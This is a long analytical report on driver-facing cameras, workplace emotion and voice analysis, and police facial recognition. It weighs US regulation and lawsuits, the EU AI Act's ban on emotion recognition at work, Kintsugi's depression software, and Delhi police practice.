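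Netradyne, a Californian company, makes a camera that was too large for the permitted area. It asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) to let it mount the camera about eight inches below the top of the area the wipers sweep, where the limit was four inches. It told FMCSA that pilot tests had found no noticeable obstruction of the driver's view. FreightWaves' *Netradyne's dashcam gets five-year federal waiver* reports that the application put the number of drivers at 300,000. FMCSA invited comments and received none.

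In December 2020 FMCSA granted a five-year exemption, explained in its *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2020). It reasoned that because lorry and bus drivers sit high up, they would lose little of their view. It also expected fleets that used the camera to become safer, but cited no crash data for this.

FMCSA then enlarged the area for everyone, at the request of the lorry maker Daimler Trucks North America. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Authorized Windshield Area* (2022) allows devices up to 8.5 inches below the top of the area swept by the wipers and adds "driver camera system" to the list of safety technologies. Thirteen of the 17 commenters supported the larger area. The commenters included the camera companies Lytx, Netradyne and Samsara.

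Some commenters said the devices would block taller drivers' view. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents self-employed truckers, argued that some of the listed technologies, such as speed management, needed more research or could cause crashes. The agency replied that it had seen no data to support this. It also found no research measuring the benefit of a larger mounting area, so it did not estimate that benefit. The only gain it quantified was $10,903 a year in saved paperwork.

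The 2022 rule sets conditions on where the device is placed, but doesn't limit what a company may record, how long it may keep the footage or who may see it. FMCSA did not assess the effect on privacy because the rule does not require anyone to collect personal information, and the transport department's privacy office agreed that the rule created no privacy risk. They read the rule correctly, since it allows companies to install the devices but doesn't require them to. But many of these devices are designed to record identifiable people at work, and no other part of the process dealt with that.

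### Amazon's delivery contractors

Amazon announced in February 2021, two months after the exemption, that it would put Netradyne cameras in its branded delivery vans. The exemption may have had little to do with this decision. Amazon probably did not need it for many of the vans, because the federal windscreen rule generally applies to vehicles rated above 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) and many of the vans are lighter.

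Biometric Update's *Amazon sends thousands of US drivers biometric monitoring consent forms* reports that in March 2021 about 75,000 drivers at small companies that contract with Amazon received forms asking them to consent to biometric monitoring, and that they had to sign or lose their jobs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised the demand and noted that Amazon's privacy policy allowed the company to use face images to confirm drivers' identities as well as to warn them about distraction.

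Vice's *Amazon’s AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn’t Make* (2021) explains what happened to the footage. When the camera detected an "event", it uploaded a clip that both Amazon and the contractor could see. Amazon rated each driver weekly, from "fantastic" down to "poor", and combined the ratings into a scorecard for the contractor. Safety and compliance made up 40% of the contractor's score. An internal document set out how Amazon counted events:

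| Measure | What counted as an event | Rate needed for a "fantastic" score |
|---|---|---|
| Following distance | A gap of 0.6 seconds or less to the vehicle in front | Typically 5 or fewer per 100 trips |
| Signs and signals | Not stopping fully at a stop sign, or an illegal U-turn; running a red light counted as ten events | 50 or fewer per 100 trips |
| Distraction | Looking down, looking at a phone or talking on one | Fewer than 5 per 100 routes |

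One contractor said that a "fantastic" score earned an extra 15 cents a package, which can come to thousands of dollars a week. Contractors passed this pressure on to drivers, and the owner of one company told them that a single event of any kind would cost them their bonus. An alert that might have helped a driver slow down therefore also reduced the driver's pay.

Drivers told Vice that the system marked them down when another car cut in front of them, or when they turned to look in a mirror. When some stopped beyond a stop sign to see round a bush, the camera recorded a violation. Several had begun to stop twice, once for the camera and once to see the road. Others covered the lens with stickers.

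Amazon said that its staff reviewed every event a contractor appealed, so that errors did not affect anyone's score. A contractor in Washington state told Vice that appeals were not worthwhile because there were too many events and too little chance of success. Both accounts could be true, since reviewing appeals does not correct errors that contractors have no time to appeal.

There is less evidence about dismissals. Multichannel Merchant's *Amazon Ups Surveillance of Contract Drivers*, drawing on CNBC reporting, says that low scores sometimes led to dismissal, but those scores came from Mentor, a separate phone app that rates driving. The drivers who spoke to Vice mostly described lost bonuses and reprimands.

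The footage can also protect drivers. One driver told researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute that he braked hard because a lorry was coming towards him in his lane, and his company sent him an angry message about it. He told the company to check the Netradyne video. "That's what saved me," he said, according to Futurism's *Driven Nuts*.

*Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (Rosenblum, 2026) reports that the cameras in Amazon's delivery vans are still in use and that drivers also log in to their work phones with facial recognition. Amazon is now preparing camera glasses for drivers. Customers will not be able to refuse having their homes photographed, according to *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon says "the intent has never been stuff like surveillance" with the glasses.

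A union could limit the use of footage through bargaining, but Amazon's drivers first have to establish whom they can bargain with. In 2023, the staff of one contractor, Battle-Tested Strategies, joined the Teamsters union. Bloomberg's *Amazon Trump Settlement Win Showed Just How Tough Delivery Drivers Have It* (2026) describes the long legal fight that followed over whether Amazon was also legally their employer. The cameras are relevant to that question. When two contractors in Portland, Oregon, ended their contracts in 2021, their lawyer cited the cameras as one way Amazon controlled their businesses.

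UPS employs its drivers directly, and its 2023 contract with the Teamsters union says that vehicles "may not be equipped with inward-facing cameras". UPS must disable any inward lens on a forward-facing device. Findijs (2025) argues in *UPS using AI surveillance cameras from Lytx to monitor drivers*, published on a socialist website hostile to the union's leadership, that UPS's Lytx devices make the ban meaningless. Whether UPS is breaking the contract depends on whether the inward functions are off, which drivers cannot easily check.

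### The Illinois lawsuits

The main American legal challenge to these cameras has come under Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act. The law requires a company to tell people in writing and get their consent before collecting scans of their faces. The company also needs a written policy on how it manages the data and when it will destroy it. People can sue over violations without waiting for a regulator to act.

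A class action filed in January 2022 concerned Netradyne cameras in a furniture retailer's lorries (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2022). The complaint, *Arendt v. Netradyne, Inc* (2022), alleges that Netradyne kept drivers' face data on its own servers, where employers could review it and Netradyne could use it for its own purposes. Bloomberg Law's *Netradyne Hit With Biometric Suit Over Distracted-Driver System* (2023) covers a second suit against the company. ID Tech Wire's *Penske Logistics Faces BIPA Lawsuit for Driver Monitoring Tech* describes a case against the haulage firm in which a former employee says the system linked "unsafe driving events" to individual drivers and alerted the firm.

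In the largest settlement for which figures are available, Lytx agreed in 2025 to pay $4.25 million. The class had about 85,000 potential members. Biometric Update's *Amazon can’t block BIPA voice biometrics case even though federal case failed* reports that about 25,000 of them lived in Illinois. Only 3,599 class members filed claims. FreightWaves' *Each driver’s payout in Lytx Illinois biometrics case* reports payments of about $631 each to Illinois residents and $845 to the others. If the whole class had filed claims, the fund would have provided about $50 per person before lawyers' fees.

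The haulage company in the same case had already paid $56,800 for the benefit of 71 drivers (Mealey's, *Driver AI Surveillance Data Collection Class Suit Settled With Lytx For $4.25M*, 2025). Another operator, Lily Transportation, agreed to pay $132,300, or an estimated $463 for each driver who filed a claim (Aljets, *Lily Transportation Driver-Facing Camera Settlement*, 2025).

Lytx denies that the law applies to it. It says its software detects behaviour, such as looking at a phone, and does not identify the driver or collect facial geometry. The judge refused to dismiss the case, and the drivers' lawyers take this to mean that the law covers face data even if nobody uses it to identify a person. The settlement left the question undecided.

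Even a clear win for drivers would have a limited effect on how employers use footage. The Illinois law is mostly about notice and consent, and Lily's settlement covered only drivers who had not consented in writing before the camera recorded them. An employer that gets written consent first, as Amazon did, can generally keep scoring drivers. EFF objects that consent is not voluntary when the alternative is losing the job.

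### Evidence on crashes

FMCSA funded a trial of video monitoring at two American haulage companies some years before it changed the windscreen rules. At first the cameras recorded without any feedback to drivers, and then managers began coaching them about the clips. Recorded safety events per mile fell by 37% at one company and 52% at the other. The 37% fall was only just statistically significant, and the trial had no comparison group. The events were mostly things like sudden braking, which are far more common than crashes.

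Later estimates applied such results to national crash records. Jeffrey Hickman of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute calculated that video monitoring could cut deaths in lorry and bus crashes by about 20%, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported. Lytx had commissioned the study, according to Automotive Fleet, and one critic said it tried to substitute technology for proper training. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2017), a motoring research charity, estimated that video monitoring could prevent up to 63,000 crashes and 293 deaths a year. Both estimates assume that nearly every operator would use the systems as well as the companies in the trials did.

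Vendors and customers report larger gains, but from weaker study designs. Samsara says that crash rates fell by 73% over 30 months in large fleets that used all its AI safety tools, against 37% in its large fleets overall, according to Construction Equipment's *Study Shows Big Safety Gains With A.I., Dual Cameras*. Fleets that use every tool may also care most about safety. Amazon said that accidents had fallen by 48% and distracted driving by 75%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon’s AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul*, but it did not describe a comparison group. The distraction figure is less reliable than the accident figure because a driver can lower it by covering the lens, while crashes are harder to hide.

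The studies suggest that monitoring combined with coaching probably prevents some crashes, though nobody has a dependable figure for how many. The coaching matters, and Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022) reports that another Virginia Tech study found it worked better within a week of the incident. The trials did not test whether docking a driver's bonus improves safety.

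Drivers generally dislike the cameras. In a 2023 survey by the American Transportation Research Institute, the haulage industry's research body, drivers who worked with a driver-facing camera gave it an average rating of about 2 out of 10. *Amazon driver breaks down the A.I. system watching workers for safety violations* (Royle, 2023) reports one driver's complaint about having to pull over for a sip of coffee. Others say the constant beeping is itself a distraction. Many lorry drivers also sleep and eat in the cab where the camera is installed.

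Amazon's drivers also face conflicting pressures. In a survey by the Shift Project (2025), a research group at Harvard, 60% of them reported frequent feedback on how fast they worked. A driver who stops fully at every sign and buckles up after every stop will deliver fewer packages an hour.

### The European rules

The EU's Regulation 2019/2144 requires drowsiness and distraction warnings in new cars, vans, lorries and buses. Drowsiness warnings became compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024 (European Commission, 2021). Distraction warnings became compulsory for new types in July 2024 and for all new vehicles in July 2026.

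A distraction warning normally needs a camera because it has to follow the driver's gaze. At speeds above 50 km/h, it must warn a driver who has looked down into the lower part of the cab for about 3.5 seconds. A drowsiness warning normally does not need a camera. The consolidated text published by the European Union (2022) defines it as one that assesses alertness "through vehicle systems analysis", and many makers do this from steering movements.

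Under the regulation, neither system may continuously record or keep any data beyond what it needs for its purpose "within the closed-loop system". This means the vehicle may use the data only to decide whether to warn the driver. Third parties, which here include employers, insurers and the police, may never have access to the data, and the system must delete the data immediately after processing.

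The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires drowsiness warnings to work without biometric information, including facial recognition. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) lets distraction warnings use cameras but forbids them to identify the driver. In the United States, Lytx argues in its defence that its software doesn't identify anyone, whereas in the EU a maker must design the system that way before it can sell the vehicle.

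This design condition is much stronger than a promise about later use, because a manager cannot score a driver on data that no longer exist. But a closed system cannot supply clips to a coach, and the best evidence for the American cameras comes from recording combined with coaching. It also cannot show that a driver was watching the road before a crash, and researchers cannot review its past alerts to find out how often they were wrong.

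The limits cover only the warning systems that the regulation requires. The vehicle rules do not prevent an employer from fitting a separate camera beside the built-in one, recording the driver with it and uploading the clips. They also do not cover vehicles that were already on the road when the requirements began.

The main limits on those cameras come from data protection and employment law. EU data protection authorities generally doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring, so a consent form like Amazon's would probably not be enough. The employer would need another legal basis and would have to show that the recording was necessary and proportionate. In some countries, including Germany, the employer would also need the agreement of the works council, which represents staff. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work does little to help drivers because the law classes fatigue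 as a physical state, not an emotion. Employers can still use footage for coaching, but they have to justify it case by case, which American companies generally do not have to do.

There is little evidence on compliance with the closed-loop rule, and no authority appears to have published a check of whether vehicles on the road delete the data. Suppliers know about the rule. *Understanding Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) systems*, a guide from the Australian camera maker Seeing Machines, describes it to customers. Drivers cannot tell whether their vehicle deletes the data. An inspector would have to examine the software and what the vehicle transmits, and might have to do so again after an update.

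## Voice and emotion analysis at work

Some employers have bought products that analyse a person's voice or face for signs of depression, stress or anger. Kintsugi, a Californian startup, spent seven years developing software that detects depression from speech and tried to get FDA authorisation for it as a medical device. It closed in February 2026 without getting a decision and released its depression software for anyone to use. An employer in the EU who used that software on staff would probably break Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which bans AI that infers emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

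### How Kintsugi's software worked

People with depression tend to speak more slowly, with longer pauses and more hesitation. Kintsugi's software looked for such patterns in the sound of speech and ignored the words. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) is the main published test of the software. The researchers recruited American and Canadian adults through social media and paid them $5 each. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire with scores from 0 to 27, and then answered "How was your day?" aloud for at least 25 seconds. The researchers obtained usable recordings from 14,898 people.

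The study used 10,442 of the recordings to train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. Mazur (2025) explains in a supplement to the study that the network learned from the questionnaire scores to predict who had scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for moderate to severe depression. It therefore learned to reproduce the results of a questionnaire that is itself imperfect, with a sensitivity and specificity of about 88% in screening for depression.

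The team then tested the network on the other 4,456 people. The network gave no answer for 920 of them, about a fifth. Among the rest, it flagged 71.3% of those who had scored 10 or more and correctly cleared 73.5% of those who had not. It was worse at detecting depression in men, flagging 59.3% of cases compared with 74.0% in women. Men made up only 27% of the training group, and the researchers suggest that the network may have learned to treat a masculine voice as a sign that someone was not depressed.

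Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and held equity in it. The sample makes the software look more useful than it would be in an ordinary workforce, because just over 45% of the volunteers had high depression scores, whereas about 8.6% of Americans have a major depressive episode. Suppose an employer screened 1,000 people, 86 of whom were depressed, and the software gave an answer for everyone. At the study's rates, it would flag about 61 of the 86, along with about 242 people who were not depressed, so four in five alerts would be wrong. The researchers intended the tool only as an aid to clinicians, who can follow up an alert with a proper assessment in a way that employers cannot.

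Evidence for the whole field is still limited. *The VOICE-DEP study protocol* (Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain et al., 2026) notes that researchers have used very different methods, mostly recorded people only once, and rarely studied patients who speak languages other than English.

### Four years with the FDA

Kintsugi wanted a De Novo decision from the FDA. Its founder, Grace Chang, described the process to an FDA advisory committee in slides titled *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*. The company had four one-hour meetings with the agency between 2022 and 2025, and much of the early discussion was about what to measure the software against. They settled on a structured interview by a clinician, a more demanding comparison than a questionnaire. BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* lists a trial planned for March to November 2025 with 1,000 participants.

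Chang's slides mention an "indeterminate rate of 35%", meaning the software would give no answer for about a third of patients. She argued that this would still be a 15-fold improvement, because doctors screen for depression in fewer than 4% of primary care visits. The 15-fold figure compares how many people get a result, without accounting for how many of the results are right.

The slides refer to Kintsugi's "FDA De Novo submission", but according to Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), the company never got to file one. Hart reports in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (The Verge) that the company ran out of money while waiting for its final submission. Kintsugi had most likely prepared much of the application but not filed it.

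Innolitics puts the cost of the regulatory work at $16 million, more than half of the $30 million Kintsugi says it spent in total. Chang told Hart that her team had spent much of its time teaching the regulator about AI, and federal government shutdowns caused further delay. When she sought more funding, one investor offered about $50,000 a week in exchange for $1 million in equity. She turned down such offers and closed the company.

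Innolitics, which sells advice on FDA applications, says Kintsugi could have avoided review by selling the software as a wellness tool, relying on the exclusion for decision-support software, or adding a disclaimer. The wellness label would have worked only if the company had stopped mentioning depression, but the FDA would probably not have intervened if Kintsugi had sold much the same software as a stress tracker. Kintsugi instead paid for trials to support a medical claim and went out of business. This is a fair complaint about the incentives, though it doesn't show that the software was good enough to authorise.

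### What Kintsugi released, and what it kept

Kintsugi announced that it was giving its voice models, methods and research to the public. The released software is newer than the version in the 2025 study. Abramenko, Stein and Vaz describe it in *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*. They built it on Whisper, OpenAI's open speech-recognition model, and trained it on about 863 hours of speech from roughly 35,000 people. The software takes a recording, ideally with at least 30 seconds of speech, and returns separate scores for depression and anxiety. The intended uses include research, support for clinicians and "continuous monitoring". The developers warn against diagnosis without clinical oversight, but the licence permits commercial use and does not limit the purpose.

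Employers and insurers could therefore run the software without the safeguards that health care normally requires, as Hart points out. Chang replied that the organisations with the strongest incentives to misuse it also face the highest barriers to deploying it, and that underuse is the more realistic risk. She has a point about large American employers, because disability law restricts medical examinations of staff. But such laws depend on employees finding out that they have been tested. Chang's slides describe the tool as running in the background of a patient's call and "invisible to the patient", which is convenient in a clinic but would also help an employer test staff secretly. Nobody appears to have documented an employer using the released model.

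Kintsugi kept a different product private. While using AI-generated speech to strengthen its health models, the team found that synthetic voices lacked the signals the software had learned to recognise in human ones. The company turned this finding into Kintsugi Signal, which detects faked voices. On Microsoft's online marketplace, Kintsugi Health offers Signal to banks, call centres and health care providers, among others, and describes it as "Built on FDA-grade AI science". The FDA has no such grade, never authorised Kintsugi's depression software and does not regulate fraud detection.

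Chang told Hart that security was part of the reason for keeping the detector private, and she would not say whether it might return to the market. The health tool moved out of medicine without having been approved, and the company used its attempt to get approval as a selling point. There is no public evidence of whether the phrase won any customers.

### From autism research to job interviews

Facial analysis had already taken a similar route. In the 2000s Rana el Kaliouby and Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on wearable technology to help autistic people read other people's expressions. In 2009 they founded Affectiva, which sold facial analysis largely to companies studying viewers' reactions to advertisements. HireVue, a video interviewing company, later used Affectiva's technology to assess job candidates.

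HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. Privacy campaigners had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, and the company said its research showed that analysing faces added little to predictions based on candidates' words. The same year Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of driver-monitoring systems, bought Affectiva. No medical regulator had to approve any of these steps. Affectiva's research on a sympathetic use may have helped its reputation, but advertisers and recruiters wanted the technology for their own reasons.

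### Whether software can infer emotions

The dispute over emotion inference is older than the software. From the 1960s, the psychologist Paul Ekman argued that a few basic emotions, such as anger, fear and happiness, produce much the same facial expressions everywhere. Many early products applied this idea by matching expressions to a short list of emotions.

In their 2019 review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time, and that people also scowl when they are concentrating or confused. A program that treats a scowl as anger would therefore miss most angry people and label some calm people as angry. The reviewers concluded that facial expressions carry some information about emotion but are too unreliable and unspecific to show what a particular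 person feels.

There is evidence on the other side. In 2021, Alan Cowen and colleagues used neural networks to analyse about six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to occur in similar situations, such as weddings or sports events, across much of the world. But English-speaking raters in India had labelled the expressions used to train the software, so it may have learned how one group interprets faces. The result is also an average over millions of clips, which can be a poor guide to whether a particular employee was angry on a particular call.

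Voice software has the same weakness, and emotion detectors are also harder to validate than Kintsugi's software was. Kintsugi could compare its results with a questionnaire or a clinician's diagnosis, but there is no equivalent test for whether someone was irritated at a given moment. Developers usually rely on actors' performances, listeners' judgments or speakers' own reports, which can disagree. High accuracy may only mean that the software agrees with the people who labelled the recordings.

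EU legislators largely agreed with the sceptics. In the AI Act's introductory text, they cite "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems and note that expressions vary between cultures, between situations and within one person. They also justify the ban on the grounds that the technology is intrusive and that workers and students have little power to refuse it. Better software would weaken the scientific objection, but detecting workers' feelings accurately would be more intrusive than guessing them badly, so the ban could still be justified.

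### The conditions of the ban

The ban was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes, and it took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission published guidelines on how to read it. They set out four conditions:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system infers emotions.
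- This happens in a workplace or an educational institution.
- The purpose is neither medical nor related to safety.

Both vendors and employers can break the ban, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, a broad category that includes faces, voices, gestures, heartbeats and typing rhythm. The ban therefore doesn't cover software that infers mood from written text, or software that records an expression without inferring an emotion from it. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but may not use AI to conclude that they are happy. An employer who paid staff for smiling, without inferring how they felt, would also seem to comply.

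"Workplace" covers offices, shops, cars and video calls, and the ban protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, but not customers. A call centre may analyse the anger in a caller's voice, for example to help its staff cope, but may not do the same to its own agents. It may analyse agents' voices for training if the results never reach human resources and cannot affect an agent's appraisal or promotion.

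Lawyers have found several weak points in the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the EU's data protection regulation defines biometric data more narrowly than the Act does, as data that can identify a person uniquely, and that the Act says its own term should be read in the light of that definition. Emotion software often doesn't need to identify anyone, so many products would fall outside the ban if a court adopted the narrower meaning. It is also unclear whether the ban covers moods, or a tool that mainly transcribes meetings and infers emotions as an extra. The text of the ban doesn't mention intentions, such as a plan to resign inferred from an employee's face, but the Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers them.

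### The medical and safety exception

The Commission reads the exception narrowly, taking medical reasons to mean the therapeutic use of medical devices with the CE mark, which shows that a product complies with EU rules. An employer cannot rely on the exception to measure general wellbeing, motivation, job satisfaction or stress, or to look for burnout or depression. Under a broader reading, a company might get around the ban by having a product certified for clinics and then selling it to employers as a medical device.

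Safety reasons cover only life and health, so an employer cannot use the exception to prevent theft or fraud. Even when life or health is in danger, the employer has to show that the system is strictly necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. The employer should also limit the duration and scale of use and the number of people affected, and the Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion first. The employer may not reuse the data for any other purpose. This directly prohibits function creep, but unlike the EU's closed-loop rule for driver warnings, it depends on the employer's conduct, because the data can still exist.

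The guidelines allow emotion recognition that helps autistic employees or students, which is close to el Kaliouby and Picard's original aim. The guidelines do not allow it in recruitment, where HireVue used facial analysis.

The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the ban. Member states can also protect workers more strongly, for example by forbidding emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

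### Pilots, depression screening and call centres

Suppose an airline uses cameras to detect drowsiness in its pilots' eyes. As with tired drivers, the AI Act treats drowsiness as a physical state rather than an emotion, so the airline does not need the safety exception. Oddly, a chemical plant that uses AI to detect dangerous levels of anxiety in a worker must meet the exception's conditions, including the bar on reusing the data, while the airline does not have to meet them for records of its pilots' tiredness. Data protection and employment law still apply to the airline, as they do to fleet cameras. If the software also reported that a pilot seemed anxious or angry, the airline would need the exception for that part. This boundary may be hard to enforce, since a tired face can look sad or bored.

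An employer might run Kintsugi's released model on recordings of staff video calls to find people who are struggling and offer them help. The Commission gives almost exactly this use, detecting depression in the workplace, as an example of what remains banned. The employer's intention to help would not exempt it from the ban, and neither would a CE mark if the purpose was to screen the workforce.

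The employer's best defence is that depression is an illness and not an emotion. Under the guidelines, identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, but this is hard to reconcile with their example about depression. A court might have to settle the point. The employer would still be processing health data, which EU data protection law allows only on limited grounds. A company doctor examining an employee who had asked for help would be in a stronger position, because the ban, as the Commission interprets it, does not cover doctors' use of these systems during examinations.

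In the last example, a call centre buys software that scores the stress in each agent's voice and shows the scores to managers. The company might say it wants to protect staff from overwork, but the guidelines specifically exclude general stress monitoring from the exception for medical and safety uses. The ban therefore applies unless the stress creates a specific danger, which is unlikely in a call centre.

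The company could get much of what it wants in other ways. It could transcribe the calls and rate the agents' words for warmth or patience. The Commission's example of permitted text analysis concerns a written article, but the reasoning seems to cover a transcript too. The company could also score the customers' voices and compare agents by how angry their callers sounded. The guidelines do not directly address this use, though it could affect an agent's pay as much as a score for the agent's own voice.

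Such scores already affect workers in Britain, where the EU ban does not apply. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed call centres in telecoms and finance. They found that 81.3% of respondents had their voices constantly recorded, typically with sentiment analysis, which rates speech as positive or negative. Union representatives said the scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. Workers described unexplained falls in their scores and worried that the software would penalise their tone or accent. They were less negative about the tools when they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Even in the EU, the ban would not cover software that rates only the words spoken.

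### Enforcement and amendments to late 2026

European regulators could act against emotion analysis before the AI Act. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, worth more than €600,000 at the time, for using software that analysed recorded customer service calls for emotions. The authority ordered the bank to stop the emotion analysis. It stressed that employees are in a subordinate position, so the bank should have weighed their interests separately from its customers'. Much of the reasoning behind the AI Act's later ban is similar.

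Enforcement of the ban has been slow. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 states in March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The trade publication UC Today complained in *EU AI Act Shock* that much of the industry had ignored the ban, without recalling products or warning customers. It expected the first major case during 2026.

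Denmark has gone further than most countries. In September 2026, its Agency for Digital Government announced that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, in industries including telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). No authority appears to have announced a fine for emotion recognition at work under the AI Act. This could mean that employers comply, or equally that few staff know when software is analysing their voices.

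Emotion recognition outside work and education is legal under the EU's AI Act but counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing and human oversight. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package also banned AI that generates non-consensual sexual images and left the workplace ban on emotion recognition in force.

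Since August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition where it is legal have generally had to tell the people exposed to it. A call centre that analyses its customers' voices therefore has to tell them so. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises companies to check this and other disclosure duties. In the United States, California has moved towards its own ban on emotion-reading tools at work (Santiago, 2026).

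## Facial recognition in Delhi and contact tracing in Singapore

Delhi's police obtained facial recognition software in 2018 through a court case about missing children, and within two years they were using it on protesters and riot suspects. In 2020 Singapore's government promised to use data from TraceTogether, its Covid-19 contact-tracing system, only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it disclosed that the police could obtain the data too. A month later Singapore's parliament passed a law restricting police access, while India has passed no law on police facial recognition. TraceTogether only used Bluetooth to log which people had been near each other, so it was not AI, but it is a useful comparison because the broken promise and the law that followed are unusually well documented.

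### The missing children case

Sadhan Haldar's 13-year-old daughter disappeared in Delhi in July 2014. He petitioned the Delhi High Court in 2017, and the judges moved the investigation from the local police to a specialist unit. According to the court's November 2018 order, *Sadhan Haldar Versus The State NCT of Delhi & Ors*, the police took six weeks to hand over the papers, and the girl was still missing.

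Bachpan Bachao Andolan, a children's charity, had told the court that it would supply facial recognition software to the government for free. Business Standard's *Police to try using software to track missing children* reports that in early 2018 the judges authorised the police to try the software for two weeks to track missing children. The police were then to file an affidavit on how well it had worked.

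At first the software seemed to work very well. In April 2018 officers used it on about 45,000 children in the city and recognised 2,930 of them as missing (Hudson, *Technology helps police identify 3,000 missing children in four days*, 2018). But that August the police told the court that the software's accuracy was 2%. In January 2019 the judges questioned the police because the software had not helped to solve any missing-children case, while more than 5,000 children who had disappeared over three years remained untraced (Manupatra, *Delhi High Court Slams City Police Over Facial Recognition Software*, 2019). By August 2019 the government put its accuracy below 1%, and the government's lawyer said the software was so poor that it sometimes matched missing boys with girls (Manupatra, *Delhi High Court Directs Delhi Police to Upgrade Facial Recognition Software*, 2019).

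The accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing how officials calculated them. They may not directly contradict the April result, because a match is only a lead until someone confirms the child's identity. But the police had not shown that the software worked for the one task the court had given them.

### Rallies and riots

The police were already using the software more widely. The Wire's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025), an investigation with the Pulitzer Center, describes how officers used it to screen the crowd at a rally held by Prime Minister Narendra Modi in December 2019. Cameras at the metal detectors captured each person's face, and the software compared it within five seconds with a set of faces the police had taken from footage of earlier protests. According to the Indian Express, the aim was to pick out "habitual protesters" and "rowdy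 elements", among others.

The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi, sent the police and the home ministry a legal notice demanding that they stop. In February 2020, replying to the foundation's request under India's Right to Information Act, the police said they had bought the software under the High Court's direction but could also use it in investigations for the "Safety & Security of general public". The Carnegie Endowment (2020), a think tank, had argued a month earlier that the court had directed "a very specific use" and that no law supported the other uses.

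It is hard to say how much the court case helped Delhi's police acquire facial recognition. Police in several other Indian states adopted it without a comparable case, so Delhi's force would probably have done so eventually. But the case let the police point to a judge's order about lost children as the system's origin, and no one had to ask a legislature first.

Later in February 2020, riots in north-east Delhi killed 53 people, most of them Muslims. The violence followed months of protest against a citizenship law that favours non-Muslim migrants. In March the home minister, Amit Shah, told Parliament that police had used facial recognition to identify 1,922 perpetrators. The police had given the software photographs from voter and driving licence records, so people with no criminal history could come up as suspects. Shah defended the software as impartial, saying it did not see faith or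 clothes, only the face.

The police later said that they had used facial recognition in more than 750 of the 758 riot cases. They had arrested 2,619 people by 2024. The Wire compares these figures with Shah's, but the comparison doesn't support its conclusion that the software accounts for at least 73% of arrests and helped to "solve" nearly 99% of cases. Police may have identified people they never arrested, and using the software in a case doesn't mean it helped to solve it.

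The Wire describes a man it calls Ali, whom police accused of taking part in a riot in which a police officer was killed. An inspector confirmed that his team had identified all 29 accused with facial recognition and image-enhancement tools. According to Ali's lawyer, the man throwing stones in the key video wore different clothes from Ali and appeared in profile, far from the camera. Ali spent more than four and a half years in jail awaiting trial before he got bail. Another accused man said police had identified him mainly by his white shirt and black trousers, an outfit several people in the footage wore. If he is right, Shah's assurance about clothes applied to the software but not to how officers used it.

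More than 80% of the riot cases that courts had decided by 2025 ended in acquittal or discharge, according to media reports that The Wire cites. Cases can collapse for many reasons, including unreliable witnesses, so these outcomes are not a good measure of the software's accuracy, but they do suggest that a match added little to a weak case. In 2021, Delhi officers told The Hindu that the software could at best narrow down suspects slightly.

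### The 80% threshold

Facial recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and scores how closely it resembles the faces on file. According to Tripathi and Jain in *Explained*, replies to the Internet Freedom Foundation in 2022 showed that Delhi Police treated a similarity score above 80% as a positive match. Police treated lower scores as false positives but could still pursue the person if they found corroborating evidence.

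A score of 80% measures how closely two faces resemble each other on the software's own scale, not the probability that they belong to the same person. The chance of a mistake depends heavily on how many faces the police search. If the software wrongly matched two strangers only once in ten million comparisons, checking a crowd against 350,000 records would still produce false matches for about 3.4% of the people not on file, or roughly 340 people in a crowd of 10,000. The real error rate could be lower or higher, and Delhi Police does not appear to have published it.

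The same replies showed that the police had not assessed the system's effect on privacy before introducing it. They had not sought a legal opinion either, according to The Wire.

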